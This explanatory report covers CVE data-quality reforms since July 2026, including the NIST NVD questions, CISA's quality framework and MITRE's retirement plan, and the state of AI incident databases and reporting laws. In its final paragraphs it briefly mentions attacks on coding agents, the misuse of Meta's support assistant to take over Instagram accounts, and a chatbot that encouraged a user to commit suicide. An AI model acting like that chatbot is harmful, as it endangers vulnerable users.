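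Jerry Gamblin, who built the OpenClaw tracker, argued at the July forum that there is no crisis. CVE exists to name vulnerabilities, so a longer list does not mean greater danger. Part of the growth comes from having more CNAs, which record flaws that once went undocumented, and only a small share of records need urgent action.

Gamblin is right that the total is a poor measure of risk. That argument applies less to errors, because a naming system also fails when a name refers to nothing or one flaw has two names. Names also create work. Participants in the forum's survey described backlogs and burnout, and Stenberg's account of curl shows how much work a single one can create.

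### Reforms since July 2026

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the July forum. It produced no clear consensus on broader changes to the CVE Program. The organisers agreed to run a larger survey, publish a summary and pick projects for working groups.

On 12 August NIST published 30 questions about modernising the NVD and asked for comments by 13 October. According to Poireault, NIST wants a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated". Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied for the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute. Their response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem, a much larger task than modernising one database.

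CISA published its quality framework on 22 September. It divides quality into four dimensions:

- **Programme governance:** open and effective decision-making.
- **Ecosystem participation:** active members from around the world.
- **Data infrastructure:** reliable systems for the programme's core work.
- **Record content:** information that defenders can trust.

*CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that CISA suggests measures for these but no targets or deadlines. For records, the measures include the share that meet set criteria and how often records need correcting after publication. The correction rate could mislead, because a CNA that never answers complaints would have few corrections, while one that reviews its old records would have many. CISA would also need to check a random sample of records.

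Drafts of the CVE Consumer Working Group's *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework* start with the tasks people use CVE records for, list the information each task needs and define a measure for every way that information can fail. Software is meant to calculate these measures, so they will probably be better at finding missing or inconsistent fields than false ones, and a fabricated record with every field filled in could still score well.

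MITRE's plan to retire its old system in 2027 is the most concrete commitment to follow CISA's framework. The CVE Foundation has proposed a public ticket system, which would let everyone involved see the status of a dispute or duplicate and might have saved the curl project from explaining itself three times.

### Better incident records

AI incident databases have three main ways to reduce errors. The easiest to adopt is a set of editorial rules such as AIID's, which requires no new law but works only if somebody updates old records when the facts change.

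Regular audits would show how often that happens. A random sample of about 90 AIID records would be enough for a rough error rate. But for the many incidents without a court judgment or official investigation, an audit could establish only whether the record matches the articles it is based on.

Mandatory reporting could supply the missing evidence. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 already require reports, but only for the most serious or safety-critical cases, and those reports go to the authorities. McGregor (2026) adds in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that no infrastructure yet exists to collect, analyse and distribute such data on a large scale. A US bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reporting.

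McGregor, who founded AIID, expected companies and governments to share incident data and has tried to explain why they mostly don't. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt somebody may have to hand it to the victim's lawyers. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Governments hesitate because data on harm can expose powerful companies to lawsuits, whereas data on security flaws helps both companies and the public.

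McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public record. A law that protected incident reports from use in court might lead companies to disclose more of them, but could also deprive victims of evidence.

McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, where reporting systems and political support already exist, and to label the data clearly as security data. Even in security, companies do not always share what they know, as the unpublished attacks on three coding agents show. The label would also matter to researchers, because a security database would include the hackers who used Meta's support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, but not a chatbot that encouraged a user to commit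 suicide.
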